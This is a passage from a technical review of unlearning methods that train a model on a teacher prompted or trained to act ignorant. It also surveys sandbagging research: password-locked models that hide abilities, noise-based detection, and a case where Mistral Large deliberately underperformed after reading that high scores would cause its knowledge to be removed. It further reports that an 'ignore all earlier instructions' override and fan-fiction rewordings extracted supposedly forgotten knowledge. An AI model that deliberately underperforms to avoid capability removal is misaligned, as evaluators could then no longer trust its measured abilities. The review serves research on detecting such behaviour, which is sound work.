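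On about a third of the questions, he also told the models to answer as a struggling undergraduate. Averaged over the four subjects, this changed each model's accuracy by about two percentage points or less, and Phi's went up. A prompted teacher that behaved this way would be almost useless if the student copied its top answers, though ELM might still amplify small shifts in the teacher's probabilities.

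E and F might have been popular because of how the test's makers arranged the options. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, checked this by rotating the options so that each got a new letter. Llama-3-8B chose E 51.2% of the time before the rotation and 49.9% after. When told to underperform, the model got 72.1% of the questions right if the right answer was at E and 4.3% if it was at A. When answering honestly, it got 38.0% right overall.

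A model that mostly picks E will agree with a real weaker model about as often as chance predicts, whatever score it reaches. However, the content still had some effect on Llama-3-8B's answers, since it repeated the same letter after the rotation on only 37.3% of questions, below the 50% threshold Cacioli had set in advance for a model that follows position. The preference for E also varied in strength. With the same model and questions, E's share was 31.8% in the first experiment and 51.2% in the second. Llama-3-8B was the only one of the three models that followed the instruction to any great extent, so the evidence for this way of underperforming comes from a single small model.

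### Training on a weaker model's mistakes

Instead of telling a model to be weak, a developer can train it on the answers of a model that really is weak. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, did this to create models with hidden abilities on which to test methods of recovering them. A password-locked model imitates a weak model unless the prompt contains a password. Its training data are

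$$D = \{(x, y) : y \sim \pi_{\text{weak}}(x)\} \cup \{(\text{pwd} + x + \text{pwd},\, y) : y \sim \pi_{\text{strong}}(x)\}$$

where $x$ is a problem, $\pi_{\text{weak}}$ and $\pi_{\text{strong}}$ are the weak and strong models that supply the answers, and the password goes both before and after the problem. For code and mathematics, the weak model was Pythia-1B, and the models that imitated it had about seven billion parameters. Greenblatt and colleagues first fine-tuned Pythia-1B on the strong model's answers, because otherwise it often made no meaningful attempt at the problems.

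The locked model learns from programs that Pythia-1B wrote and got wrong, so the errors come from a model that could not do better. The training data don't describe a weak model or ask for mistakes. A prompted model has to invent its errors, using its knowledge of the right answer and whatever it has learned about people and models that get things wrong.

A locked model learns from a separate weak model rather than from one prompted to act weak. Its failures therefore show how well a student can learn to imitate a teacher that is actually weak.

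Imitating a weaker model can greatly lower a model's performance. When Tice and colleagues added random noise to the weights of one of these locked models, based on DeepSeek's 7B mathematics model, its accuracy rose fivefold on average. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the locked model must have solved at most a fifth of the problems.

Very little further training restores the lost performance. Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a single good solution was often enough to recover most of it on tasks that require long answers, such as writing programs. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a program. Training on good solutions from one area of mathematics also improved performance in the others.

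A strong model may have difficulty copying every error of a weaker one. Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned locked models on answers from Llama-7B, a model of intermediate strength, and the locked models ended up more accurate than Llama-7B. The researchers suggest that the locked models may have been unable to imitate Llama-7B's errors fully. Even extra training on a few of the original weak model's answers slightly raised accuracy on two of the four tasks, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

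One likely difficulty is that many errors follow no rule the student could learn. If Pythia-1B fails one problem and solves a similar one by luck, the student can't tell from a new problem whether Pythia-1B will solve it. It can learn only how often Pythia-1B fails on problems of that kind.

### Adding noise to the weights

Tice and colleagues wanted to detect sandbagging without needing any good solutions. They reasoned that small random changes to a model's weights should make an honest model worse, but might disrupt a sandbagging model's underperformance before they damage its abilities. They drew the changes from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation that rose from 0 to 0.01 in 100 steps. They repeated this with five sets of random numbers and computed

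$$\phi = \frac{m}{b}$$

where $b$ is the accuracy without noise and $m$ is the best accuracy at any noise level. The table gives some of their results. For the two password-locked models, "answering normally" means that the prompt contained the password.

| Model and test | $\phi$, answering normally | $\phi$, underperforming |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, WMDP | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3-8B, school science | 1.03 | 1.97 |
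| Mistral-7B, WMDP | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| Phi-3-medium, WMDP | 1.05 | 2.58 |
| Phi-3-medium, school science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Mistral-7B, password-locked, WMDP | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| DeepSeek-7B, password-locked, mathematics | 1.00 | 5.00 |

Noise raised every model's score more when the model was underperforming than when it was answering normally. A simple classifier given only $\phi$ separated the two conditions with 96% accuracy, including on models it had not been trained on.

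Some of these gains are less impressive than they look, because noise could raise a score just by making the model guess at random. Phi-3-medium was prompted to get the vast majority of questions wrong. Its score on the science questions rose tenfold, so it must have started at or below about 10%, well under the 25% or so expected from guessing. Random guessing alone would therefore have raised its score at least two and a half times. If it started equally low on WMDP, guessing could explain its whole gain there. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B were prompted to get about three quarters of the questions wrong, which is roughly what guessing would give, so if Mistral-7B complied, its gain on WMDP required real knowledge.

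Mistral Large underperformed without being told to. The prompt asked it to do its best, but a note in the files it read warned that if it scored high on arithmetic, the developers would withhold it and remove its knowledge of arithmetic. It solved 66.6% of 30 mathematics problems, but solved all of them with the right noise added to its weights. This partly answers Summerfield and colleagues' objection, since the explicit instruction was to perform well. However, the effect is fragile, because the model returned to full performance when Tice and colleagues deleted a phrase telling it that its answers were being monitored.

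The method must try many noise levels and keep the best result, and a single set of random numbers is often not enough. For Llama-3-8B, only 61% of single trials beat the highest $\phi$ of the honest model. In a later test, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) found the method unreliable because noise sometimes also improved models that were not deliberately underperforming.

The experiments suggest that prompting a teacher to be weak adds a fairly fragile behaviour on top of abilities that stay intact. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so the password-locked models are more informative. Their weakness was in the weights, and random noise could still undo part of it.

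### What a trained imitator learns

Gan and colleagues compared a trained imitator with its weak teacher in more detail. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on the answers of the smaller Qwen3-1.7B by low-rank adaptation, which ELM also uses, and then scaled the correction $BA$ to each weight matrix $W$ up or down:

$$W_\alpha = W + \alpha BA$$

The factor $\alpha$ controls how much of the training's effect the model gets, from none at $\alpha = 0$ to all of it at $\alpha = 1$. Larger values exaggerate what it learned. The researchers could choose $\alpha$ on one set of questions and come close to a target score on another. When they aimed for 72% and 54% on the reasoning questions, the model scored 72.2% and 55.9%. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, lowered accuracy by at most 13.4 points. Adding noise to the weights had almost no effect until the model suddenly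 collapsed.

The trained model thus matched a score far better than the prompted ones. To see whether it also matched the weak model's answers, Gan and colleagues set $\alpha$ so that the two models had the same accuracy:

| | Weak model | Trained imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between difficulty and being right | −0.60 | −0.35 |
| Share of answers on the most popular letter | 27% | 46% |

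The imitator missed more easy questions than the weak model did and got more hard ones right. It also came to favour the letter D, which accounted for up to 97% of its new errors at lower target scores. Two Llama models trained in the same way favoured A. When the researchers reordered the answer options, the preference stayed with the letter rather than the content.

Much of the apparent loss of ability came from a nearly constant bonus that training gave to the answer D. It added about 1.14 to D's raw score, which the model converts into a probability, and so roughly tripled D's odds against any other letter ($e^{1.14} \approx 3.1$). The trained model switched to D first on the questions where the original model had been least sure. In one test, subtracting the average bonus raised accuracy from 52.6% to 73.2% and cut D's share of answers from 70% to 13%. Across the tests, this correction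 recovered 52% to 59% of the lost accuracy.

The teacher really was weaker, and its answers were spread almost evenly over the letters, so the student did not copy its preference for D from the teacher. Presumably the student favoured D because this was a much easier way to produce wrong answers at the required rate than working out which questions Qwen3-1.7B would fail. A score near 25% on WMDP can come from the same shortcut, since a model that always answers D will score about 25% if the right answers are evenly spread. The unlearned Llama-3-8B that Gu and colleagues tested, which chose option E 71% of the time whatever that option contained, probably had a similar preference.

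This shortcut depends on the format. When the models had to write structured requests to outside software, the Qwen imitator's errors were much closer to the weak model's. Gan and colleagues measured a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.09 between the two distributions of error types, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. ELM trains on passages from papers, which have no answer letters to favour, but other shortcuts may exist, such as always choosing a vague word or changing the subject.

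Reading individual answers would not have revealed the imitator's preference for D, which appeared only in the totals. Each wrong answer looked like a plausible mistake. When people sorted the reasoning errors into categories such as calculation, method or comprehension, the imitator's distribution matched the weak model's, with a divergence of 0.00. The setting also transferred poorly, missing its target by an average of 14.2 points on two other benchmarks. A developer who tuned a student to the right level of ignorance on one quiz could therefore find it much more or less knowledgeable on another.

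### Errors on easy and hard questions

The correlations in the last table depend on a measure of difficulty. Gan and colleagues estimated it with item response theory, a method from educational testing, by giving their 1,985 questions to twelve respondents. The theory predicts the chance that a test-taker with ability $\theta$ answers a question correctly as

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

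where $b$ is the question's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Suppose a model with $\theta = 0$ gets two questions with $a = 1.5$, an easy one with $b = -2$ and a hard one with $b = 2$. It has a 95% chance of getting the easy one right and a 5% chance with the hard one. Getting only the easy one right has a probability of 0.91, and getting only the hard one right has a probability of 0.002. Both results are one out of two, but one is about 400 times less likely than the other.

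Person-fit statistics apply this comparison to a whole test and flag patterns that are improbable for someone with that score. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tried one such statistic on models told to be extra cautious on selected questions. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models, it caught at least 80% of the altered ones. But the questions were requests for harmful help, where a "correct" answer is usually a refusal, so the caution raised the models' scores. The statistic might do better or worse on a test of knowledge. It also does little to detect a change that affects all questions evenly, because that looks like a change in ability. This is an advantage when testing an unlearned model, because a student that has really become worse at virology should pass.

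Models prompted to play pupils seem to match real pupils more closely on which questions are hard than on which mistakes they make. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), open-weight models played mathematics pupils of different skill levels. The difficulty of a question for the simulated pupils correlated with its difficulty for real ones at 0.75 for grade 4, 0.76 for grade 8 and 0.82 for grade 12. But the simulated pupils' most common wrong answer did not reliably predict the real pupils' most common wrong answer.

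This is close to the second row of the first table, where the imitator fails the same questions as the weaker model but gives different wrong answers. That might be good enough for removing dangerous knowledge, as long as the wrong answers don't reveal the right ones. But the correlation of 0.82 is based on averages over many simulated pupils, so it doesn't show that a model can predict what a particular pupil or weak model will get wrong.

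In conversation, prompted models often fail to make the learner's mistake. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) tests simulators on moments in tutoring sessions where a real learner made an error. Four baseline simulators answered without any error in 82% to 93% of these cases. When one learner expanded $3(n-4)$ as $3n-4$, for example, all four gave the correct $3n-12$. The paper's own simulator, which was trained to model how learners think, gave the learner's wrong answer. On two sets of conversations, it closely reproduced 31.5% and 56.5% of real errors, matching the kind of knowledge involved, the place of the error and its mechanism. These rates were 1.8 and 5.1 times those of the best baseline. Training on real mistakes therefore helps in conversation too, but the trained simulator still failed to reproduce many errors closely.

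Simulated programming errors seem less realistic on harder problems. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) measures how many edits would turn a simulated faulty program into the nearest real one. For Gemini 2.5 Pro with step-by-step reasoning, the average was 62 on problems that few students struggled with, 83 on those of medium difficulty and 75 on the hardest. Longer programs leave room for more edits, so if the harder problems needed longer solutions, program length may explain part of this increase.

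*Take Out Your Calculators* also reports that models with weaker mathematics mostly simulated pupils better than stronger ones did. Its explanation is that a model can simulate someone who struggles only if it finds the problems difficult itself. If the same is true of virology, a prompted teacher will simulate ignorance less faithfully as its knowledge of the subject grows, and the models with the most dangerous knowledge will be the hardest to use as teachers. A separate weak teacher would avoid this problem, but it would write clumsier English, and the experiments by Gan and colleagues suggest that a student may learn a shortcut instead of the teacher's gaps in knowledge.

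## How a teacher's errors reach the trained model

A student trained to match a prompted teacher copies the teacher's mistakes along with the behaviour the developer wanted, because the loss measures only how far the two models' outputs differ. How closely the student copies a mistake depends on the loss, the text both models process during training, and what else the developer trains the student to do.

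### An 8% leak

Suppose the teacher, told to act as if it had never heard of Harry Potter, still gives a probability of 8% to the answer the student is meant to forget. As with ELM's loss, a student that minimises the cross-entropy between the teacher's distribution $p$ and its own distribution $q$ also minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$. This divergence is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise, so the student's loss is lowest when it also gives that answer a probability of 8%.

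The slope of the loss shows how the student gets there. A language model computes its probabilities from a raw score $z_w$ for each word, and

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_w} = q(w) - p(w)$$

If the student starts out giving the answer a 60% probability, the slope is 0.52 and training lowers the answer's score. If another part of the training has already pushed that probability down to 2%, the slope is −0.06 and training raises the score. A leaky teacher therefore limits how much the student forgets, and it partly restores the answer if the student has already forgotten more than that.

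A test of the student's top answer would usually miss an 8% leak, but ten replies sampled at random from the student have about a 57% chance ($1 - 0.92^{10}$) of including the leaked answer at least once.

The teacher's errors can cancel out if they go in both directions. Suppose the teacher gives the right answer too much probability on some questions and too little on others. If the student can't distinguish the two kinds of question, its loss is lowest when it gives the average probability. A leak always raises the probability of the right answer, so averaging doesn't remove it. Since the student starts with the same knowledge as the teacher, it could learn the leak as a general rule, such as giving the right answer a probability of about 8%, and apply it to questions outside the forget set.

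### How the loss treats a leak

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is not symmetric. $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ weights each word by the teacher's probability, and $D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ weights it by the student's. Both are zero when the two models agree, so the direction doesn't matter if the student can match its teacher perfectly. Real students don't match perfectly, because training ends, few weights can change, or another loss favors different outputs. The table gives both divergences for a teacher that puts 8% on the answer and 92% on a refusal.

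| Student's probability for the answer | $D_{KL}$(teacher ‖ student) | $D_{KL}$(student ‖ teacher) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 8% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.15 | 0.21 |

The first direction penalises a student heavily for dropping the leaked answer. The second penalises dropping it only lightly and keeping too much of it more heavily, which is what a developer would want here, but the student may learn only one of the teacher's refusals. Chen and colleagues chose the first direction so that their student would learn the whole range of suitable refusals, but this also makes the student keep whatever the teacher leaks.

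DUET compares the student's raw scores with the teacher's only for the teacher's top candidates for the first word of the reply, and Zhong and colleagues use the top 1,000. The comparison uses the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small differences and in proportion to large ones. This loss doesn't weight words by probability, so a word with a probability of one in 100,000 counts as much as the top word if it is among the 1,000. Under cross-entropy, it would hardly affect the training. So if the right answer is anywhere in the top 1,000, the student learns to copy the teacher's score for it. If it isn't, the loss doesn't act on its score directly, and the score could stay high, though changes to the shared weights will probably move it too.

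### Four kinds of error

A prompted teacher can make errors other than leaking the answer. In each case below, copying the error would lower the student's loss.

| Error | Example in a Harry Potter teacher | Where to look for it in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked answer | Gives "Quidditch" a probability of 8% | Forced-choice tests, repeated sampling |
| Trace of the persona | Mentions that it is a novice, or that it has unlearned the books | Open replies |
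| Ignorance that spreads too far | Won't answer questions about owls or railway stations | Questions on the retain set and nearby subjects |
| Inconsistency between prompts | Denies knowing Harry's best friend, but completes "Harry and his best friend" with "Ron" | Reworded questions, unfinished sentences |

A stronger instruction may reduce one error and increase another. "Refuse everything" should reveal less of the forgotten knowledge than "answer as a novice", but it would also make the teacher refuse questions on every other subject. A developer therefore can't rank two prompts only by how rarely the teacher gives the forgotten answer.

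### One student, several prompts

To test the effect of the prompt, Zhong and colleagues trained the same model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with teachers given different prompts. They trained each student on 100 questions about Harry Potter and 100 unrelated ones. For the main version, Claude Sonnet 4 kept rewriting the teacher's prompt until performance on trial questions stabilised.

The table's scores for forgotten and retained knowledge are ROUGE-L scores, which measure the longest sequence of words that a reply shares with the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. They are not percentages of correct answers. A refusal scores close to zero whether or not the model knows the answer.

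| Model | 500 Harry Potter questions | 100 retained questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.99 | 84.29 | 61.46 |
| Teacher with the tuned prompt | 4.52 | 80.09 | 61.46 |
| Student, tuned prompt | 5.98 | 78.33 | 61.45 |
| Student, "Don't answer any question related to Harry Potter" | 10.14 | 81.98 | 60.71 |
| Student, "Do not answer any question" | 25.59 | 50.54 | 60.87 |
| Student, "Shorten your answer" | 27.58 | 83.50 | 61.45 |

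With the tuned prompt, the student scored close to its teacher on all three tests. The gap of 1.46 points on the Harry Potter questions is too small to interpret, because the paper's other tables give scores of 4.86 and 6.12 for what seems to be the same student. On the retained questions, the teacher lost 4.2 points and the student 6.0. The student's loss may not have been inherited, because it did no better (77.82) when Zhong and colleagues left the instruction off for those questions. The tuned prompt also left the teacher's MMLU score unchanged, so it did far less damage than Thaker and colleagues' instruction did on HellaSwag.

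The prompt about shorter answers has nothing to do with Harry Potter, yet the student's score fell by 12.4 points, presumably because its replies changed in length or wording and overlapped less with the reference answers. This student is a better baseline for the other students than the original model is. The teacher told to refuse everything improved forgetting by only 2 points over this baseline.

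That result is odd, because a teacher that refused everything should have produced a student that scored near zero on both sets of questions. Either the teacher often answered despite its instructions, or the student learned only part of its behaviour. Zhong and colleagues report the teacher's scores only for the tuned prompt, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It does show that MMLU is poor at detecting ignorance that spreads to questions the model should still answer. The student lost 34 points on the retained questions but less than one on MMLU, where the model picks a lettered option and a tendency to refuse may not affect its score.

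Some of a student's faults come from its training settings rather than its teacher. When Zhong and colleagues raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, from 3 to 7 millionths, the student's Harry Potter score fell to 2.76, below the teacher's. Its retained score also fell, to 52.83, compared with the teacher's 80.09. At a rate of 1 millionth, the student scored 24.76 on Harry Potter, about as badly as the one whose teacher refused everything. The training settings thus mattered as much as the prompt. DUET also worked less well on other models, lowering Mistral-7B's score from 50.40 to 24.58 and Qwen2.5-3B's from 31.89 to 16.72.

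The number of the teacher's top words that the student was trained to match mainly affected how much other knowledge it kept. With only the top word, the student scored 5.66 on Harry Potter and 63.23 on the retained questions. With 1,000 words it scored 6.12 and 76.33, and with 5,000 words it scored 9.62 and 74.59. Zhong and colleagues attribute the weaker forgetting at 5,000 words to noise from low-scoring words. Leakage would have the same effect, since a longer list is more likely to include the right answer.

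### Teachers that disagree

Zhong and colleagues also averaged the raw scores of several teachers. In one mixture, three separate prompts told the model to act as if it had never known the books, to decline politely, and to refuse for policy reasons. Another mixture combined one prompted teacher with two models that had already gone through unlearning, one by gradient ascent, which is pretraining in reverse, and the other by a gentler variant called negative preference optimisation. They also tried the gradient-ascent model as the only teacher.

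| Teacher | 500 Harry Potter questions | Retained questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tuned prompt | 4.86 | 78.33 | 61.52 |
| Three prompts | 9.77 | 81.02 | 60.13 |
| One prompt and two unlearned models | 10.28 | 58.58 | 45.43 |
| The gradient-ascent model alone | 19.54 | 42.86 | 54.53 |

Gradient ascent tends to destroy general knowledge, and some of this damage passed to the students, mostly through the retain set. When the student learned from the mixture only on the forget set, its retained score recovered to 82.83 and its MMLU score to 61.04, though its Harry Potter score rose to 14.92.

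Zhong and colleagues think that the three prompts did worse than one because the teachers favoured different words, which left the student without a clear direction. Averaging the teachers' raw scores may also amplify their leaks of the right answer, because it amounts to multiplying their probabilities, taking a root and rescaling. Suppose each of three teachers gives 91% to its own way of starting a refusal, 2% to each of the other two, and 5% to the right answer. Each refusal opening then averages $(0.91 \times 0.02 \times 0.02)^{1/3}$, or about 0.071, and the answer stays at 0.05. After rescaling, the answer has 19%, nearly four times what each teacher gave it, because the teachers agree on the answer's probability but not on how to start a refusal. Averaging the probabilities instead would have kept it at 5%.

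### Weaknesses that stay with the prompt

A teacher's weakness reaches the student only if it affects the scores the student trains on. Zhong and colleagues added an instruction to ignore all earlier instructions and asked the 500 questions again.

| Model | Without the added instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.99 | 40.59 |
| Prompted teacher | 4.52 | 37.62 |
| Student | 5.98 | 7.27 |

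The teacher went back almost entirely to its original behaviour, while the student hardly changed. The student's input contained no earlier instruction to ignore, and the training questions never included an attempt to override one.

Other attacks worked better. When Zhong and colleagues rewrote the standard 100 questions as requests for fan fiction or for educational purposes, an automated judge found the target information in 35.6% of the student's replies. The same attacks on three models unlearned by other methods gave rates of 38% to 44%. These figures don't show whether the student learned the weakness from its teacher. Testing that would require attacking the teacher too.

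The student had a milder problem with unfinished text. When asked to continue passages about Harry Potter, it scored 7.14, compared with 26.48 for the original model, but its score on passages about other subjects fell from 65.75 to 55.26. Another student scored 1.58 on the Harry Potter passages and 67.19 on the others. Its teacher had an instruction written for continuing text, and its training items were statements instead of questions. The teacher has to act ignorant in the same format in which the student will later have to.

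### A teacher that finishes the answer

Chen and colleagues' method, Forget-Aware Self-Distillation, deals with one predictable leak, which is that the teacher tends to complete an answer once part of it has appeared in a reply. They used a benchmark of invented people, each with a photograph and a biography, and first taught the profiles to Qwen3-VL-8B. The teacher's prompt says that it has no information about the person and should reply only that it doesn't know. But if the name is Jasper Norwood and the student has already written "Jasper", the prompt does little to stop the teacher from continuing with "Norwood".

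Their remedy is to remove the answer from the teacher's distribution and rescale the rest:

$$\tilde p(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } v \in B \\[4pt] \dfrac{p(v)}{1 - \sum_{u \in B} p(u)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $B$ is the set of blocked tokens. It always contains the first token of the answer and of its known variants. It contains a later token only immediately after the part of the answer that precedes it, so "Norwood" is blocked after "Jasper" but stays available in other contexts. If the teacher gives "Norwood" a 60% probability after "Jasper", masking sets that to zero and multiplies every other probability by 2.5.

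The student trains on three losses at once. For each question about a person to be forgotten, it writes eight short replies, and the masked teacher scores every word of them. A second loss lowers the probability of the answer directly. It compares the student with the original model at each token $y_t$ of the answer, given the question and the preceding part of the correct reply, $c_t$:

$$\rho_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t) - \log \pi_0(y_t \mid c_t), \qquad L = -\frac{2}{\beta}\sum_t \log \sigma(-\beta\rho_t)$$

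where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $\beta = 0.4$. The slope of each term with respect to $\rho_t$ is $2\sigma(\beta\rho_t)$. This equals 1 at the start and falls to about 0.27 once the student gives the token a hundredth of its original probability. For the people whose profiles should stay, a third loss trains the student to match a teacher that has been given the correct answer.

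The slope of the second loss explains why an unmasked teacher is a problem. If the teacher gives "Norwood" a probability of 60% and the student's is already near zero, matching the teacher pushes the token's score up with a slope of about 0.6. If both losses acted on the same token with equal weight, this upward push would be more than twice the remaining downward push.

### What masking and suppression contribute

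Chen and colleagues removed the parts of the method one at a time and tested each version on the same 120 multiple-choice questions about the people to be forgotten. The model could decline to answer in the first column of the table but had to choose a letter in the second. The number of correct answers is in brackets, and the last column gives the percentage correct for people whose profiles the model should keep.

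| Version | Free to decline | Forced choice | Retained people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.67% (74) | 64.17% (77) | 59.79% |
| Complete method | 5.00% (6) | 15.83% (19) | 62.33% |
| Without masking | 16.67% (20) | 21.67% (26) | 57.04% |
| Without direct suppression | 42.50% (51) | 50.00% (60) | 49.18% |
| Without acted ignorance | 53.33% (64) | 58.33% (70) | 60.17% |
| Without the retained people | 3.33% (4) | 8.33% (10) | 2.24% |

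Masking clearly helped when the model could decline. The model got twenty questions right without masking and six with the complete method. Even if no question appeared in both groups, a split this uneven would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

In the forced-choice test the difference was only seven questions, which could well be noise. The probability of getting such a difference by chance depends on how many questions changed in each direction. It would be about 1.6% if exactly seven questions changed, all in the same direction, and more than a third if the two versions got entirely different questions right. These calculations cover only chance variation in the questions. If Chen and colleagues trained each version again from a different random start, the scores might shift by several points more.

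The two middle rows of the table show that each loss achieved surprisingly little alone, though together they cut the number of right answers to 19 out of 120. Without direct suppression, the student learned to decline gracefully but still picked the right letter on 60 questions. That is 17 fewer than the original model, but accuracy on retained people also fell by more than 10 percentage points, so much of the drop may be general damage. Chen and colleagues take this result as evidence that refusal alone can hide knowledge. But direct suppression without the acted ignorance did no better, with 70 right answers, and the ten-question gap could be chance. Chen and colleagues describe the two losses as complementary, but the ablation doesn't show why they work so much better together than alone.

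In the version without direct suppression, the masked teacher presumably never revealed an answer, but the student still kept most of its knowledge, so leakage can't be the whole reason acted ignorance fails to remove knowledge. Training on "I don't know" responses doesn't teach the student which letter to prefer when it has to choose.

DUET seems to contradict this. Zhong and colleagues also ran it on Zephyr-7B with prompts that told the teacher to refuse questions about dangerous biology or cybersecurity. Without any direct suppression, WMDP scores fell from 63.7% to 29.4% in biology and from 43.7% to 26.6% in cybersecurity, close to the 25% expected from guessing. One possible reason is that DUET trains the first word of the reply, which in a multiple-choice test is the answer letter. The training could have scrambled the scores of the letters, or made the model favor one of them, without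 affecting the knowledge behind them. Rotating the answer options would test this.

In the last row of the table, the student generalised ignorance too widely even though the teacher made no errors. The teacher was right to claim ignorance on every question it saw, but the student had no examples of people it should still recognise, so it also declined every question about these retained people.

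### Whether the student avoids the right answer

A model that guessed on the forced-choice test would average 30 right answers out of 120 and would get 19 or fewer only about one time in a hundred, so a lower score is not always better. By that standard, the version without masking, which got 26, looks more like an ignorant model than the complete method does. Masking carries this risk because it gives the right answer zero probability in the target, while a truly ignorant model would give it some small probability. The student could therefore learn to avoid the right answer.

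Chen and colleagues checked for this inverted knowledge by ranking the four letters by their probability and recording where the right one came.

| Model | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77 | 31 | 11 | 1 |
| Complete method | 19 | 36 | 36 | 29 |
| Expected from guessing | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

If the student had reversed its ranking, the right answer would have come last far more often than chance. It came last 29 times, and guessing would give about 30. A chi-squared test of all four counts against 30 gives $p = 0.091$, so the counts are compatible with guessing, though mild avoidance of the right answer would also explain why it came first less often than expected.

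The student's low score would be of little use to someone trying to recover the answers. Ruling out its first choice and guessing among the rest gives about 28%. Always taking its second-ranked letter gives 30%, though that figure is helped by choosing the rank after seeing the results. Chen and colleagues also rotated the options so that each appeared once under every letter. The student then averaged 27.7%, compared with 56.0% for the original model. Its low score in the original order therefore seems to come from the position of the answers, and there is little sign that it knows the right answers and avoids them.

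The score of the version trained without the retained people is more suspicious. It got 10 answers right, about four standard deviations below the average for guessing, so it either avoided the right answers or strongly favoured certain letters.

### New wordings and new pictures

The student's ignorance was uneven across inputs. It answered 5% of the original questions correctly, where it could decline to answer. On a separate test set with reworded questions and altered photographs of the same people, it was right 40% of the time, compared with 61% for the original model. The altered photographs were probably responsible, because rewording alone did not raise accuracy, which averaged 3.9% across three paraphrases of each question. The smaller Qwen3-VL-4B was much better at simulating ignorance, with only 7.5% correct on the test set. LLaVA-1.5-7B still got 35.8% right, down from 41.7%.

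None of these tests checks for the leak that masking is meant to stop. Chen and colleagues started the student's reply for it and describe this as supplying the target answer, but according to their appendix, they supplied only a neutral opening such as "The correct answer is:". The student then scored 1.7%. A more relevant test would start the reply with "Jasper" and check whether the student continues with "Norwood".

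### Whose text the teacher scores

The leak depends on the text the teacher is given, so the source of that text matters. In *CUSE*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same benchmark of invented people. The teacher was a frozen copy of the model, told to withhold the target information. In one version the teacher scored fixed replies, and in the other it scored replies the student had just written.

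| Version | Multiple-choice accuracy on people to forget | Accuracy on retained people |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.2% | 60.7% |
| Fixed replies | 57.0% | 60.3% |
| Student's own replies | 11.2% | 60.5% |

The student forgot almost nothing when it was trained on fixed replies. Ding and colleagues explain that fixed text doesn't match what the student writes as its behaviour changes during training, so the corrections come in the wrong places. The teacher's tendency to finish an answer may also contribute. If the fixed replies were the correct answers from the forget set, the teacher would have read the beginning of each answer and then favoured the rest.

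However, training on fixed text can still work. ELM trains on fixed passages from papers and lowers WMDP scores, perhaps because its exponent, which ordinary matching lacks, amplifies even a faint difference between the two prompts.

CUSE also gives more weight to words that depend strongly on the person's identity, up to three times as much as the rest before rescaling. To find these words, Ding and colleagues swap the person's face or name for someone else's and measure how much less probable each word of the reply becomes. Accuracy on the people to forget was 11.2% with this weighting, 24.0% with equal weights and 28.0% with random weights. Because the weighting concentrates training on the words that carry the knowledge, the student would presumably also learn a leak more thoroughly if the teacher leaked on those words.

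### The novice in ELM's answers

A student can also learn the role its teacher was playing. Gandikota and colleagues include a sample in which a model edited with ELM replies to a question about a protein made by the Epstein–Barr virus. The reply soon turns into a comment on someone else's article, with the words "does the novice writer really not know", followed by a complaint that the writer has changed the subject to television and video games. The question mentioned neither a novice nor an article, but the word "novice" does appear in the prefix that ELM uses to build its target.

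ELM's formula could easily introduce the word "novice" into the teacher's output. Prompts tend to make their own words more likely. This effect largely cancels for the subject's name, because both prefixes contain it, but only one prefix contains "novice". If that made the word even 5% more likely under the novice prefix than under the expert one, an exponent of 500 would multiply its odds by about 40 billion. The replies used for the fluency loss would then contain the word too.

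This explanation is an inference from one sample, and it doesn't fit that sample perfectly, because the same reply also mentions "the experts", a word the formula should suppress. Counting how often the original and edited models write "novice" in a few hundred replies would show whether the persona leaves a trace.

There is stronger evidence of another trace, in the student's wording. The stock sentence in ELM's fluency training proposes changing the topic to "something more fun and interesting". In the reply about the virus, the edited model suggests "something more fun and carefree". Asked about influenza in another sample, it requests a different topic, "Anything fun, exciting, non-sciencey, please?" The change of subject is intended, but the similar wording shows how closely a student can reproduce the text it learned from. Users can also tell from these replies which subjects somebody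 has tried to remove.

DUET is less exposed to this problem because the student learns only the first word of the teacher's reply. For ELM, a developer could mask "novice" in the target, as Chen and colleagues mask a name. Masking would not remove a trace spread over many ordinary words, such as a beginner's chatty tone or a habit of changing the subject.

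## Ignorance signals that need no role-play

Several methods compute the ignorance target without telling the model to play a role or decline to answer, so that training doesn't pass on a persona or refusals. Each method alters the original model's predictions by a fixed rule, based on a guess about how a truly ignorant model's predictions would differ.

### Targets built from the novels

Eldan and Russinovich's method from 2023 uses two such rules. One compares the original model with a copy trained further on the Harry Potter books. If the extra training raises a word's score, the rule treats the word as Harry Potter knowledge and lowers its score:

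$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{original}} - \alpha\,\max(0,\; v_{\text{further}} - v_{\text{original}})$$

Here $v$ is the raw scores of the words and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The rule assumes that training on the books again changes the model in the same direction as training on them the first time. It may miss what the model has learned best, because further training hardly changes the score of a word the model already predicts with near certainty.

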